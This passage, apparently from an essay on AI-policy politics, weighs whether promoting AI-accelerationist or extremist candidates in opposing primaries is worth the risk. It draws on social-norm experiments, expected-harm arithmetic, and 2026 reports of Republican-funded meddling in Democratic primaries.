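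Among people who had not heard the forecast, 54% agreed to the donation when it was anonymous, but only 34% agreed when someone might ask about it. The gap disappeared among those who had heard the forecast, and also when the researchers repeated the experiment after Trump's victory, even without the forecast. The news did not make people more willing to donate in private, so it seems to have reduced their embarrassment rather than changed their opinions. In a second experiment, people were less harsh toward someone who had expressed a xenophobic view if that view was common where the person lived.

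This is the danger in amplifying accelerationists. Many engineers and investors may privately want no AI rules but hesitate to say so, and a win by a candidate who openly held that view would show them how many others share it. A bad loss might have the opposite effect, but Bursztyn and his colleagues did not test that. Their experiment also concerned only one view and one very prominent politician, and a new member of Congress would attract far less notice.

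### Weighing a likely gain against a rare disaster

Helping an extremist win a nomination usually brings only a somewhat better chance at one seat, and occasionally it puts the extremist in office. Whether the gamble is worthwhile depends on how much less likely the extremist is to win than a moderate from the same party, and how much more harm the extremist would do in office.

Suppose a moderate opponent has a 50% chance of winning. If nominating an extremist cuts that chance by 35 points, the low end of Hall's original estimate, the extremist has a 15% chance. The switch reduces expected harm as long as the extremist would do less than 3.3 times as much harm in office as the moderate (0.50 ÷ 0.15). But if the penalty is smaller and the extremist still has a 40% chance, the limit falls to 1.25 times. Many Democrats who supported the ads in 2022 believed that election deniers threatened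 democracy, which would make an election denier far more than 1.25 times as harmful as an ordinary Republican.

All six nominees lost in 2022, but that is weak evidence about the size of this risk. If each had a 10% chance of winning, and their chances were independent, all six would still lose 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Their chances were also linked, since a better year for Republicans would have helped all of them. A party that backs several extreme opponents may therefore lose no offices to them in most years and several important ones in a bad year.

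The other side can copy the tactic. In 2026, groups such as Lead Left PAC and Progressive Champions PAC promoted left-wing or scandal-damaged candidates in Democratic primaries. *Political dirty tricks upend midterm races across the country* (Axios, 2026) reports that federal filings in June showed Republicans were behind the groups, and that the tactic had mixed results. One group spent over $1 million on Maureen Galindo, a Texas candidate whose comments many considered antisemitic, but she lost in a runoff. *GOP sparks fury with apparent meddling in Democratic primaries* (Axios, 2026) quotes Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, as saying that Democrats had "probably ... taught the Republicans a lesson".

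In the theoretical model from *Mutual Party Extremism* (Welch, 2026), a party can sustain extreme candidates only if the other party's candidates are extreme too. A party that helps an extremist win the other side's nomination may therefore make it easier for its own extremists to win. If the other party retaliates by doing the same, extremism could become safer for both.

A nominee seems less likely to lose for being extreme on AI than for the general extremism that Hall measured. Voters can notice general extremism in many ways, but few choose a member of Congress because of AI, so a candidate could oppose every AI rule and lose almost no votes. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats, where Hall found almost no penalty for extremism. Helping an accelerationist win a primary in one of those districts would probably send an accelerationist to Congress.
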